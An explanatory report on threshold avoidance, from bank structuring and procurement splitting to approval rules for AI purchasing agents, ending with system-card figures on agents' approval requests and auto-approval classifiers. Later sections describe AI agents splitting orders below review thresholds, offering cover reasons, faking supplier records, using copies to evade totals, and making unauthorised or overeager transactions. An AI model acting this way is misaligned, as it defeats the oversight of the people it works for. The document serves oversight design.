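Most currency transaction reports go unread. Of the 167 million that businesses filed from fiscal 2014 to 2023, investigators opened about 5.4% through FinCEN's portal. That figure leaves out agencies that search copies on their own systems. GAO included most of those systems in a count for 2023 and found that, in that year, investigators opened less than 3% of the decade's reports. Both counts are rough, because an investigator can read a summary without opening the report, or download thousands of reports without reading them.

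The reports can still be useful despite the low share, because investigators search them much as people search a phone book. In GAO's survey, an estimated 96% of law enforcement agencies had used them between January 2021 and January 2024. But about 90% could have used suspicious activity reports instead, and 64% could have done so about as efficiently. This suggests that much of the information is also available in suspicious activity reports, which are less than a quarter as numerous.

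The criminal investigators of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, are among the heaviest users of bank reports. In fiscal 2025, almost 89% of their investigations had a main subject who appeared in at least one report, but only 11.7% began with one, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Bank Secrecy Act Filings Used in Almost All IRS-CI Investigations*. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that opposes the reporting system, takes the 11.7% to cover only suspicious activity reports and gives 9.2% for currency transaction reports. Either way, most investigations started without a report. The 89% is also weaker evidence of the reports' value than it seems, because anyone who runs a busy restaurant probably appears in the database.

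### Seizures from lawful businesses

The government could also take money from people it never prosecuted. The 1986 law allowed civil forfeiture of money involved in structuring, and the US Supreme Court noted in Ratzlaf's case that such forfeiture had no "willfulness" requirement. In 2013 the IRS took almost $33,000 from Carole Hinders, who ran a cash-only Mexican restaurant in Iowa. She said her mother had told her that smaller deposits saved the bank paperwork. Prosecutors never charged her, and the government eventually returned the money.

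Cases like hers were common. In 2017 the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration examined a sample of structuring forfeitures and found that 91% involved money from legal sources. The purpose requirement should have protected people like Hinders, but investigators often inferred the purpose from the pattern of deposits and interviewed the owner only after taking the money.

The IRS announced in 2014 that it would generally stop seizing legally earned money for structuring alone. Congress passed a similar limit in 2019, which allows the IRS to seize money for structuring only if the money came from an illegal source or the owner split the deposits to hide another crime. Structuring legally earned money is still a crime.

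### A threshold that inflation has lowered

The Treasury has never adjusted the $10,000 threshold for inflation. GAO calculated that $10,000 in 1972 was worth about $72,880 in 2023. If prices have risen by 3% a year since then, it would be about $80,000 today. An inflation-adjusted threshold would have eliminated at least 90% of currency transaction reports in each year since 2014.

In real terms, the threshold is now about an eighth of what the Treasury first chose. FinCEN looked at the threshold in 2004 and 2019 but didn't change it. Congress then required a review by January 2022, and the Treasury still hadn't issued it in July 2024. FinCEN does adjust its penalties for inflation, as Anthony (2026) of the Cato Institute pointed out to Congress.

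One likely reason for the delay is that banks pay for the reports and investigators get them free. GAO calculated from FinCEN's estimates that each report costs $3.40, but some banks and credit unions put the cost between $10 and $81. For 20.5 million reports a year, the total would be about $70 million at FinCEN's figure and $1.7 billion at the highest one. Complying with the Bank Secrecy Act as a whole costs an estimated $59 billion a year, according to a letter from members of Congress summarised by Orrick (2026), a law firm.

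Bills in both houses would raise the threshold to $30,000 and then adjust it for inflation. The House bill, described in CU Times (2025), passed committee in March 2026. Senators introduced theirs in October 2025 (Mondaq, *The "Streamline Act" Seeks To Raise Reporting Thresholds*). FinCEN's director said in July 2026 that the Treasury might act itself, although its pending rule did not include an increase (Roland, 2026, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*). In September the Treasury secretary told a House panel that the administration was moving towards looser reporting requirements (Hill, 2026, *Bessent Teases Higher AML Reporting Thresholds For Banks*).

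Investigators mostly oppose raising the reporting threshold. An estimated 76% of agencies in GAO's survey thought it would hurt their ability to fight crime. Accounting Today's *IRS-CI uses bank filings in nearly all investigations* adds that in nearly half of the investigations IRS agents opened in fiscal 2025, the main subject had a currency transaction report below $20,000. This is not strong evidence that small reports help investigations. GAO's figures imply that about 65% of all currency transaction reports are for $20,000 or less, so many subjects would have one even if it had contributed nothing to the investigation.

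FinCEN has lowered the threshold in a few places. In March 2025 it told money-transfer businesses in 30 postal areas near the Mexican border to report cash transactions above $200. After a federal court temporarily blocked that order, FinCEN replaced it with a $1,000 threshold, as the ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN releases new southwest border geographic targeting order* (2025) explains. The latest version runs from September 2026 to March 2027, according to the National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses*.

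These orders expire within 180 days unless FinCEN renews them, so someone has to reconsider the threshold regularly. The invented distributor's owners could put a similar expiry date on their $10,000 threshold. They could also charge the cost of reviews to whoever sets the threshold, which would give that person a reason to notice when it is too low.

### When an AI agent does the splitting

Ratzlaf left plenty of evidence of his purpose, but an AI agent might leave none. Training for speed could make a purchasing agent favour $9,900 orders, and it could also teach the agent to split a $27,000 order into three of $9,000 without writing down a plan to avoid review. If an officer asked why, the agent might answer that smaller orders reduce the risk of damaged stock, and the officer would have no reliable way to tell whether this was the real cause.

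The distributor can require approval without settling this question. The structuring law considers purpose because people can go to prison for breaking it, and a shop that takes $9,000 a day needs protection from that. If the distributor adds three innocent orders together, the main harm is a ten-minute review. Its rule should therefore add up related payments whatever the agent's reasons, though it still has to define which payments are related. The agent's purpose matters later, when the firm decides whether to retrain or replace the agent.

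A one-day limit would also be much too short, because an agent can schedule eight payments over eight days in a few seconds, whereas Ratzlaf needed a limousine and several banks to buy his cheques. The harness could instead keep a 30-day total for each supplier. This would catch the three $9,000 orders, but it would also send an officer many small, unrelated invoices from regular suppliers.

Cash reporting also has the advantage that the bank has the duty to report and the customer is the one trying to avoid it, as the dissenters in Ratzlaf's case pointed out. The distributor could easily lose this advantage, because a purchasing agent might create the supplier's record, describe the order and make the payment. If the agent entered one supplier under three names, the harness would keep three separate totals and none would reach $10,000. The owners should have the harness keep the payment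 log and let only a person or a separate system add suppliers.

The harness also has a more complete record than any of Ratzlaf's banks had, because each bank knew only about its own transactions. If three agents each pay the same supplier $9,000, the harness can immediately add the payments together. Unlike Mr Smith's businesses, the agents all spend the same firm's money, so the harness shouldn't need further evidence that they are connected. This works only if agents can't pay outside the harness, such as with a company credit card.

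Cash reporting differs from human approval in an important way, since a currency transaction report doesn't stop the transaction. The casino could have taken Ratzlaf's $100,000 and filed its report afterwards. Businesses normally have 15 days to file, so they can add up a day's cash after the customers have left. The distributor's harness, by contrast, has to check the running total before each payment. It can hold the second $9,000 payment, but by then the firm has already sent the first.

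Leaving a report unread also does less harm than leaving an approval request unread. An investigator may find a report useful years after a bank files it, but an approval request protects the distributor only if an officer reads it before the payment goes out. If the officers examined only 5.4% of their 400 monthly requests, they would examine about 22.

An agent may also have a stronger incentive to split an action than a bank customer has to split a cash transaction. Asking for approval always delays the agent and may lead to a refusal, whereas investigators will probably never open the form filed on the customer's transaction.

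The distributor could use both methods. The harness could log all 1,800 monthly payments above $2,000 without holding them, and require approval only for those of $10,000 or more. An officer reviewing a $12,000 payment could then search the log for earlier, smaller payments to the same supplier.

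## Adding up related decisions: procurement law and a clause for AI agents

To add up related payments, the distributor needs a definition of "related", and governments have long had to write one for their own purchases. Officials generally have to advertise a large contract and let firms compete for it, which can take months. Below a set value they can use a quicker procedure, so an official in a hurry, or wanting to help a friend's company, has a reason to split one large purchase into several small ones.

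### How public buyers define one purchase

Under Article 5 of the EU's 2014 procurement directive (Directive 2014/24), a contract's value is the total the buyer expects to pay before value added tax, including any options and renewals. A one-year cleaning contract for €100,000 with two optional renewals on the same terms therefore counts as €300,000.

Article 5 also restricts splitting. A buyer may not choose a valuation method with the intention of escaping the directive. Nor may it subdivide a purchase with the effect of escaping the directive, unless "objective reasons" justify the division. The procurement scholar Sanchez-Graells, in *No special rules for calculation of value thresholds*, treats both as rules against the strategic use of thresholds. The ban on subdividing depends on the result, so nobody has to prove intent, and the buyer has to justify the division. Article 5 doesn't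 list the objective reasons, but a town that repairs one school roof in March and another in October after a storm would presumably have one.

Buyers often divide a purchase into lots for good reasons, such as letting small firms compete. The directive allows this but uses the lots' combined value to decide whether it applies. Suppose a city buys €300,000 of office furniture as desks (€130,000), chairs (€90,000), cabinets (€50,000) and lamps (€30,000). The total exceeds the city's €216,000 threshold, so the directive applies to every lot. The city can exempt lots of less than €80,000 each, as long as the exempt lots make up no more than 20% of the total, or €60,000 here. It could exempt the cabinets or the lamps, but not both.

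The city must add desks and lamps together because they count as similar supplies. The directive's preamble, quoted in training material from Serbia's Public Procurement Office (2018), defines similar supplies as products for identical or similar uses that a firm in the trade would typically stock. Its examples are office furniture and a range of foods. For building work, the city must add together everything that belongs to one project, even if the parts have little in common, like the bricks and wiring of a new school.

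For regular purchases, the buyer counts either what it spent on the same type of contract over the past 12 months or what it expects to spend over the next 12. If the city buys €20,000 of paper a month, the purchase counts as €240,000. If a service contract has no fixed term or total price, the buyer multiplies the monthly cost by 48.

A large authority must normally add up the purchases of all its units, but a unit that is independently responsible for its own buying, as a school might be, can count its purchases separately.

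American federal law puts more weight on the buyer's purpose. Under *13.003 Policy* (2025), a section of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), officials may not split a requirement "merely to" use simplified procedures or avoid the duties that come with a larger purchase. The government is rewriting the regulation, and the interim text, *FAR Overhaul*, keeps the ban on dividing requirements to use simplified procedures. The Defense Acquisition University's guide, *Contracting Cone*, also warns against splitting the smallest purchases. But the word "merely" in 13.003 gives a defence to any buyer with another plausible reason for splitting. An agent that says it orders in small lots to reduce damaged stock could use that defence every time.

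Britain's *Procurement Act 2023* forbids authorities to use their discretion over a contract's value in order to avoid the law. If several contracts cover things that could reasonably come under one contract, the authority must value each as if it included them all, unless it has good reasons not to. An authority that can't estimate a contract's value must treat it as above the threshold. An official still has to judge what could reasonably be one contract, though the government calls its valuation rules "a simple methodology" in its *Guidance* on them, updated in March 2026.

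### Current thresholds and pending changes

The European Commission revises the EU's thresholds every two years, and its latest revision lowered them slightly. Britain's thresholds are similar in size but include value added tax. Both sets apply in 2026 and 2027.

| | Building work | Central government's goods and services | Other authorities' goods and services |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, before tax | €5,404,000 | €140,000 | €216,000 |
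| UK, including tax | £5,193,000 | £135,018 | £207,720 |

In the United States, a federal official can make a "micro-purchase" without asking for competing quotes if the price is reasonable. In October 2025, the limit for micro-purchases rose from $10,000 to $15,000, and the limit for simplified procedures rose from $250,000 to $350,000 (GSA, 2025). The government calculated the increases using the consumer price index for April 2025 (Federal Register, 2025).

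The GSA has since proposed raising the limit for simplified procedures to $500,000, which would need Congress's approval, according to Mondaq's *GSA And OMB Propose Legislative Changes To Advance The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul* (2026). Under the higher limit, an official buying $450,000 of equipment would have no reason to split the purchase to stay within it, but one buying $550,000 still would.

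Separately, the council that writes the regulation proposed permanent versions of several rewritten parts on 18 September 2026, with comments due by 19 October and no date for the final rules. The law firm Wiley notes in *FAR Council Issues Second Round Of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026) that officials making certain simplified purchases from a single source would no longer need a formal finding that only one source is reasonably available, and would only have to document their decision and reasons. This would reduce paperwork, but if the procedure for larger contracts stays as burdensome as it is now, it would also give officials more reason to keep purchases below the threshold. The distributor could weaken the same incentive by reviewing requests quickly.

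### Finding splits in the data

An auditor can look for avoidance without examining contracts individually. The auditor groups contracts into bands by size, fits a smooth curve to the counts in bands far from the threshold, and compares that curve with the actual counts near the threshold. An excess just below the threshold and a gap just above it, a pattern economists call bunching, suggest that buyers are adjusting their purchases.

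Suppose the curve predicts that the distributor will make 80 payments a month of $9,000 to $10,000, and 70 of $10,000 to $11,000. If the real numbers are 130 and 30, there are 50 more payments than predicted just below the threshold and 40 fewer just above it. Some agents have probably trimmed orders to get under the threshold, for example from $10,500 to $9,900. Splitting leaves a different pattern, because an agent that turns a $27,000 order into three of $9,000 adds three payments below the threshold and removes one far above it. The auditor should therefore also look for several payments to one supplier within a few days.

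Purchases can also bunch just below a threshold for innocent reasons. People like round budgets, and a supplier may sell a standard package for $9,950. A change in the threshold helps to rule these out. If American officials used to make many purchases at $9,900 to stay under the old limit, there should have been fewer of them after the limit rose in October 2025, and a new cluster should have appeared near $14,900, while the price of a supplier's standard package would have stayed the same.

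*Manipulation of Procurement Contracts* (Palguta and Pertold, 2017) studies a change of this kind, a Czech reform that let officials choose which firms to invite to bid for contracts below certain values. After the reform, contracts began to bunch just below the new thresholds. Contracts in that range also went more often to firms with anonymous owners. Anonymity doesn't prove corruption, but it could help an official hide a share in the winning firm.

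In *Discretion and Favoritism in Public Procurement* (2024), Szűcs studied a Hungarian reform that removed the duty to hold open auctions for contracts below a threshold. Agencies again set contract values below the threshold to avoid auctions. Simply comparing contracts on either side of the threshold is therefore misleading, because the contracts that officials choose to move may differ from the rest. Szűcs also used the timing of the reform to address this, and found that the extra freedom raised prices and sent work to less productive firms.

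### Whether more discretion does harm

Evidence from Italy is more favourable to discretion. *The Effect of Discretion on Procurement Performance* (Coviello, Guglielmo and Spagnolo, 2018) compared public works just above and just below the value at which buyers had to hold an open auction. Below that value, buyers could more easily restrict who was invited. The same firms won repeat contracts more often, but the outcomes were no worse and may have been better. This held when the researchers took account of local corruption and how well the courts worked. Buyers may get better value when they can rehire a builder who finishes on time than when they must accept the lowest bid from a firm they don't know.

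In *Rules Versus Discretion in Public Procurement*, Carril (2021) found that officials making smaller US federal purchases also bunched contracts below a threshold, but estimated that the stricter rules above it prevented only modest waste compared with the cost of following them. Carril, González-Lira and Walker found that advertising US defence contracts to more bidders lowered initial prices but led to more delays and cost overruns.

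So bunching shows that a threshold affects behaviour, but not that the public loses money. The Hungarian and Italian results may differ because the officials, contracts and courts differ, and four countries are too few to tell which of these matters most. The studies also compare two ways for people to choose a supplier, and an Italian official below the threshold still has a reputation and a career to protect. The distributor would instead compare a payment that a person approves with one that no person sees.

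The distributor can measure this by comparing the prices, late deliveries and fraud losses on its orders of $8,000 to $10,000 with those on its orders of $10,000 to $12,000. If the smaller orders turn out no worse over a year, the owners have some reason to raise the threshold.

### A clause for the distributor

Suppose a purchasing agent splits a $60,000 purchase of shelving from one supplier into seven orders of about $8,571. Each is below the $10,000 threshold, so none needs approval. If the harness adds up the firm's orders from that supplier over 30 days, it holds the second order, which would bring the total to about $17,143. The first order has already gone through, but it commits the firm to less than $10,000, which its owners were willing to risk.

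The owners could write:

1. An officer must approve any order or payment that would bring the firm's total commitments to one supplier to $10,000 or more over 30 days. A payment for an order already in the total does not count again.
2. The same limit applies to the total for one task, whichever suppliers receive the money.
3. Both totals cover every agent and copy of an agent, and every outside agent acting for the firm. Suppliers that share an owner or a bank account count as one.
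4. Refunds and sales to the supplier do not reduce either total.
5. The agent's reasons for dividing an order make no difference to whether it needs approval.
6. An officer may give a supplier or a task a standing approval with a ceiling. Anything outside its terms needs separate approval, whatever the amount.

The fifth line leaves out the "objective reasons" exception on purpose. The firm may have a good reason to divide an order, such as a trial purchase, but if an agent could skip approval by giving such a reason, it would learn to give one. An officer can accept the reason during the review.

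Adding up payments by supplier would still miss seven orders that went to seven suppliers. The directive's test of similar supplies would combine them, but it would also combine all the heaters that a heater distributor buys. The second line groups orders by task instead. If an officer tells an agent to fit out a new warehouse, the harness attaches a label to that instruction and to every order that follows from it, including orders placed by other agents. The agents must not be able to change the label or start a new task to keep orders out of the total.

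An agent could get around the 30-day period by placing one $8,571 order every 31 days. Buying all the shelving would then take about six months, which makes this less attractive than splitting an order over a week. The owners could add a second limit of $50,000 over 12 months, which would stop the sixth order.

### Standing approvals for routine suppliers

Without its last line, the clause would generate many needless approval requests. Suppose a packaging supplier delivers every working day and the distributor pays it $1,500 each time. The seventh payment brings the total to $10,500, and the total then stays above $10,000, so the harness would hold every later payment as well. With 40 such suppliers, the distributor would generate 40 requests a day, about a fifth of what the officers can review.

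The harness could reset the total to zero each time an officer approves a payment. That would cut the requests to one in seven, or about 1,430 a year, but they would still take 238 hours. From most of them, the officer would learn only that another packaging delivery had arrived.

With a standing approval, an officer examines the arrangement once. The packaging supplier's approval could allow one year of payments for boxes and tape to one named bank account, up to $2,000 at a time and $35,000 in any 30 days. The supplier's normal deliveries cost about $31,500 over 30 days, so they go through without further review. Even if an officer spent an hour on each of the 40 suppliers, the work would take 40 hours a year.

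The ceiling also catches split purchases. If an agent tried to add $60,000 of shelving to this supplier's bill in parts of $8,571, the harness would hold the first part because it exceeds $2,000. If the agent disguised the shelving as 40 extra payments of $1,500 for boxes, the total would pass $35,000 after two or three payments.

An officer should judge a standing approval by everything it permits. European buyers value a framework agreement, which sets the terms for later orders, at the most they expect all its contracts to be worth over its whole term, and British law does the same. On that basis, the packaging approval is a decision about roughly $426,000 a year. In the United States, *FAR Overhaul* limits each purchase under a blanket purchase agreement, a similar standing arrangement, to the value allowed for simplified procedures. A limit on each purchase would not be enough at the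 distributor, because an agent can make any number of purchases.

Standing approvals need updating as spending changes. If deliveries fall by half, about $19,000 a month under the ceiling goes unused, and an agent could spend it without the officers noticing, so the harness should report the unused amount to them. Before adopting the clause, the owners could test it on last year's payment log and count how many requests it would have created, since the estimate of 40 regular suppliers may be wrong.

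### One total for every agent

Suppose the purchasing agent runs as seven copies, and each copy orders $8,571 of shelving. If the harness keeps a separate total for each copy, no total reaches $10,000. The directive's exception for independent units would make this worse, because each copy could arguably count as responsible for its own buying, even though, unlike a school, it has no staff or needs of its own.

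A shared total can still fail if the copies act at the same moment. All seven could check the total, see zero, and place their orders before the harness has recorded any of them. The harness should reserve each amount before it releases the order, and process orders for the same supplier or task one at a time. Banks use similar locks to stop two people from both withdrawing the last $100 in an account.

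Outside agents are harder to include because they may not work through the distributor's harness. Suppose the distributor pays a logistics company $9,000 to manage its warehouse project, and the company's agents order $60,000 of shelving on the distributor's behalf. If the harness counts only the fee, the arrangement needs no approval. When the distributor hires the company, the harness should count the fee plus the full amount the company may spend, a total of $69,000. The contract should also forbid the company from passing on more authority than it received.

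American law has a precedent for tracking spending through subcontracts. A clause quoted in Redstone GCI's *what is a split purchase in government contracting* forbids federal contractors to split their subcontracts to avoid reporting them. But the clause relies on contractors to obey it, and the distributor would likewise have to trust any supplier whose systems it can't inspect. The distributor could limit its exposure by giving the outside agents a payment card with a fixed balance.

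### Drift without any large decision

Each of these totals combines things of one kind, such as money for one supplier or orders for one task, but an organisation can also change through unrelated decisions. Over two years, the distributor's agents might replace its telephone line with a chat service, stop advertising for apprentices, prefer suppliers whose catalogues software can read, and shorten the monthly report to the owners. Each step could save money, and each agent could be honest about its reasons. By the end, elderly customers would have gone elsewhere, nobody would be learning to run the warehouse, and the owners would know less about their own firm.

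A clause about splitting wouldn't cover this, because nobody split anything. If the agents' payments below $10,000 average $2,200, these small decisions add up to about $99 million a year, more than half of what the firm spends.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make this argument about whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment*, which describes how people could lose influence without any AI system seizing power or disobeying anyone. Economies, states and cultures have served human interests partly because they needed people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. As AI takes over those roles, institutions can keep running without human participation and have less reason to serve those interests. Votes and consumer choices may then lose influence too, and a loss in one area can speed up the loss in another. For example, a rich company that no longer needs workers could lobby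 for laws that suit it.

The argument is a forecast, and it has weak points. Good agents might tell the distributor's owners more about the firm than its former managers did. Some of the changes may also be what the owners wanted, though they can't approve of changes they haven't noticed. The owners keep the legal right to replace every agent, but that right is much less useful if nobody else can run the warehouse.

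One reply is to limit the total change that agents can make. The irreversibility budget for military agents wouldn't cover most of the distributor's changes, because the firm could have reversed them at the time, but the owners could set budgets for other things they care about. For instance, agents might need approval once they have ended ten supplier relationships in a quarter, or moved 5% of customer enquiries from people to software. Such limits would slow the drift only in what the owners thought to count, which probably wouldn't have included apprentices.

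In a regular review, people can consider changes that nobody predicted. Every quarter, the officers could compare the firm with a written description of whom it serves, whom it depends on, and which jobs its people can still do without agents. They should use the description that the owners last approved, even if it is several years old. If the share of enquiries that a person answers falls by 3% each quarter, no quarterly report will look alarming, but a share of 60% will fall to about 33% in five years.

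If all eight officers spent two days' review time on this each quarter, it would cost $9,600 and displace 384 ordinary approvals. They would also have to collect some of the evidence themselves, by phoning former customers or running part of the warehouse for a day without agents, because the agents' own summary could leave out whatever they had overlooked. The review can only restore what still exists, and keeping a few trained people and a second supplier costs money every year, even when the firm doesn't need them.

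Periodic review works better for a single firm because it doesn't depend on someone choosing the right quantities in advance. It helps much less with competition between firms. If a rival drops its apprentices and its telephone line and cuts prices by 4%, the distributor's officers may see exactly what they are losing and still approve the same changes.

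## Combining the tests into tiers and deciding who applies them

The distributor now has tests for size, changes to the organisation, irreversibility and effects on outsiders, plus a clause that adds up related orders. Its owners still have to combine them into one rule and name the approvers. One officer can quickly approve a $12,000 order for pallets, but a merger needs the owners' approval.

The owners could sort actions into tiers, which are classes of decisions that share the same approver and the same procedure:

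| Tier | What puts an action here | Who approves | Deadline | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | No trigger below applies, or a standing approval covers the action | Nobody | None | The agent acts, and the harness logs it |
| Act first, then report | Protective steps listed in advance, such as stopping deliveries of contaminated food | An officer, afterwards | Two hours | The step stays in force, and the harness alerts a deputy |
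| One officer | Commitments of $10,000 or more, counting related orders; payments to a new bank account that the supplier hasn't confirmed; contract signatures; damage above $10,000 that the firm can't repair within a working day; refusals, dismissals and worse terms for a person; cutting off a dependent supplier | An officer with no stake in the action | One working day, with a deputy taking over halfway | The action doesn't go ahead |
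| Two officers | Commitments of $500,000 or more; contracts that could cost over $2 million or state no maximum; possible injury; more than $50,000 of total harm to outsiders; dealings with directors, officers or their relatives; new powers for agents | Two officers with no stake in the action | Two working days | The action doesn't go ahead, and the harness tells the owners |
| Owners | A merger, dissolution, the sale or pledge of a quarter of the firm, changes to its constitution or to this table | A majority of the owners | 20 days | The action doesn't go ahead |

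An action that meets triggers in several tiers goes to the highest of them. For example, one officer can approve most contract signatures, but the supply contract that might lead to an $8 million claim needs approval from two. An action that would have the same effect as a listed one goes to the same tier.

The $500,000 figure is the accountants' 5% of pre-tax profit, and the 20 days match Delaware's notice period for a shareholder vote. The owners could reasonably choose other numbers, and may have to, depending on how many requests the table produces.

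### Why one serious feature should be enough

Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, recommends a simpler version with three tiers in *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*. Agents take low-risk, reversible actions alone, tell an operator about medium-risk actions, and wait for approval before taking any action that is high-risk or irreversible. As in the distributor's table, a single serious feature is enough to require approval.

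The owners could instead rate every action from 1 to 10 on each test and require approval when the average reaches 5. Suppose an agent wants to erase the only copy of the firm's old contracts. This might rate 10 for irreversibility, 1 for size because no money changes hands, and 1 for its effect on outsiders:

(10 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 4

The agent could then erase the contracts without asking anyone, while a $15,000 order that the firm can cancel for a fee might be rated 6, 5 and 5, average 5.3 and go to an officer. Averaging lets a low rating cancel out a high one, but the low cost of erasing the contracts doesn't make them recoverable.

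Giving some tests more weight doesn't solve this. For a 10 on one test and a 1 on each of the others to reach 5, the weight w of that test must satisfy

10w + (1 − w) ≥ 5

so w must be at least 4/9. All three tests would need that much weight, but weights have to add up to 1, and three times 4/9 is 4/3. Lowering the cut-off to 4 would catch the erased contracts, along with every action that rates a mild 4 on all three tests. Adding more tests makes the average even less sensitive. With six tests, one 10 and five 1s average only 2.5.

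When any one test is enough to send an action for approval, needless referrals from all the tests add up. If six tests each caught 40 harmless actions a day, the officers could receive 240 needless requests a day. The owners should then improve whichever test causes the most needless requests.

This approach can also miss an action that is fairly bad in every way. If an action needs approval only when it scores 8 or more on at least one test, an action that scores 7 on all three goes ahead without it. The owners could catch such actions by also requiring approval when the average score is 6 or more. Like the general standard against avoidance, the average should only add to the actions that need approval.

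Scores can also help rank the queue. When 30 requests are waiting for an officer, the harness could list them by nearest deadline rather than by age, and sort those with the same deadline by score. If a score is wrong, the officer may read a request too late and the firm may lose a day or a good deal, but the action still can't happen without approval.

### What silence should mean

When nobody answers a request, the harness should normally treat it as refused. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends passing an unanswered request to other reviewers or managers, or falling back on a safe default, typically blocking the action.

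The opposite rule, letting unanswered payments through, would attract fraud. Once fraudsters learned of it, they would send their invoices when the officers were away. In the earlier example, six of the 400 payments above $10,000 each month were bad, or 1.5%. At that rate, letting an unanswered $12,000 payment through would lose $180 on average, which is less than the cost of a day's delay if that were $500. But with fraudsters exploiting the rule, far more than 1.5% of the unanswered payments would be bad.

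Most urgent payments are predictable. The firm knows when wages are due, so an agent can ask for approval a week early, or the officers can give the payroll a standing approval. The second tier covers emergencies that nobody can predict, and its fixed list of steps prevents an agent from declaring its own emergency.

An officer's silence is harder to interpret when the proposed action is a refusal. If an agent proposes to dismiss a warehouse worker and no officer answers, the worker keeps the job, which is a sensible default. But if the agent proposes to turn down a household's request to pay for heating in instalments, blocking that refusal doesn't give the household heating. The harness should keep passing such requests to other officers until someone decides, and report overdue ones to the owners.

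### What an approval covers and when it expires

After an officer approves an action, the agent might do something slightly different. In the opinion piece *An AI agent’s biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, the behavioural scientist Tsipursky imagines an employee who approves an agent's purchase of machinery. Two minutes later, the agent finds a revised spreadsheet, increases the quantity and changes the delivery address. Tsipursky argues that the approval should lapse if the supplier, destination, total value or payment instructions change materially.

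The distributor's harness could save the details that the officer saw and compare them with the order just before sending it. A small fall in price needn't require another approval, but any price increase, new address or new bank account should. The approval request has to show the officer those details, because the harness can't check an order against a request that reads only "Continue with supplier task?"

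OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, uses a narrow form of approval when its automatic reviewer refuses an action. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the user can then approve one retry of that exact action, but the reviewer checks the retry and can refuse it again. For ordinary requests, users can also approve a whole type of action for the rest of a session. This is convenient, but it works like a standing approval with no spending limit. AWS advises tying such permissions to a specific command or resource, making them revocable, and excluding riskier actions or asking again at set intervals.

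Approvals should expire because circumstances can change after they are given. Suppose an officer approves $60,000 of shelving on Monday, and by Thursday the firm has decided to close the warehouse. An agent that placed the order on Thursday would be acting on an outdated approval. Tsipursky gives five minutes as an example of a time limit. The distributor could allow until the end of the next working day for a payment and a few months for a merger. Each approval should also work only once, or an agent could pay the same invoice twice.

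### What fixed code can judge

Before any of these procedures begins, someone or something has to assign the action to a tier. Fixed code does this most dependably when the trigger is a fact the harness can read. It can compare an amount with $10,000, check whether the firm has paid a bank account before, count the customers affected by a price change, and detect when an agent places ten times its usual number of orders at three in the morning.

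Code can't interpret a purpose, so it would miss the $6,500 settlement that admits a defect and the lease that an agent accepts by email.

AWS nevertheless recommends that fixed logic make the final decision, optionally using a language model's advice after rechecking it. A language model that reads the same untrusted documents as the agent might classify a dangerous request as low-risk because of something in those documents, which can't happen with code that reads only the amount.

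### How reliably an agent asks for approval

The agent doing a task knows the most about it, so it could decide for itself when to ask for human approval. OpenAI trains its agents to do this and has published how often they asked for confirmation in tests that required it. The table combines figures from OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

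| Model | Financial transactions | High-stakes messages | General test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent (July 2025) | 100.0% | 99.9% | 91.0% |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 100% | 98% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 98% | 99% | 93% |

OpenAI considers the 91.0% an underestimate because its test wrongly counted some confirmations as failures. The tests may also have changed between models, so the small differences in scores mean little. But the table shows no clear improvement over a year, even though the models became much more capable.

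At 98%, an agent would fail to request approval for eight of the distributor's 400 larger payments each month. Fixed code would hold all 400, so the firm has no reason to rely on the agent for these. The agent's judgement is more useful for actions that code can't classify, but those are closer to the general test, where GPT-5.6 Sol missed about one confirmation in 14. These scores also don't count needless requests, so an agent that asked before every action would score 100%.

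Agents do worse when the situation is confusing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes office tasks made deliberately difficult with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. OpenAI ran the tasks with and without a written policy telling the model when to ask for approval.

| Model | Unauthorised transactions without the policy | Unauthorised transactions with the policy |
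|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.8% | 4.3% |

The policy prevented about four-fifths of Sol's unauthorised transactions, so the distributor should give its agents a copy of the rule. But even Astra, the newer and more careful model, made unauthorised transactions in 4.3% of these tests. The rate in ordinary work is probably lower, since OpenAI designed the tasks to cause mistakes.

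### How reliably a separate model sorts actions

A separate model can read an email or a contract and has no task of its own to finish. One of the best-documented examples comes from the AI developer Anthropic, whose programming agent, Claude Code, used to ask users for approval before running most commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how the company replaced most of those requests.

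Fixed rules first allow actions that change nothing, such as reading a file, and edits inside the user's project, which the user can review and reverse. A separate model checks all other actions in two stages. It makes a quick yes-or-no decision that leans towards blocking, then reconsiders any action it would block at greater length.

Anthropic tested this on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, 52 real "overeager" actions, and 1,000 invented attempts to leak data. In an overeager action, the agent is trying to help but goes further than the user would approve.

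| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick judgement only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but more than doubles the number of missed overeager actions. The 17% is also uncertain, because it represents about nine actions out of 52, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the 52 from sessions where an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later, so the set excludes overeager actions that nobody noticed. Those might be harder for the model to detect too.

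Suppose six of the distributor's 40,000 daily actions are serious only because of their purpose, so code can't detect them. At Anthropic's rates, a separate model would catch five of the six and block 160 harmless actions, so about one blocked action in 33 would be serious. With the quick judgement alone, the firm would miss about two serious actions a week instead of one a day, but would block 3,400 harmless actions every day.

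The firm doesn't have to send every blocked action to an officer. Anthropic's system returns the refusal to the agent, which can look for a safer method. After three refusals in a row or 20 in total, the system stops the agent so that a person can step in. OpenAI reports that in its internal use, Codex found an acceptable alternative after more than half of the refusals.

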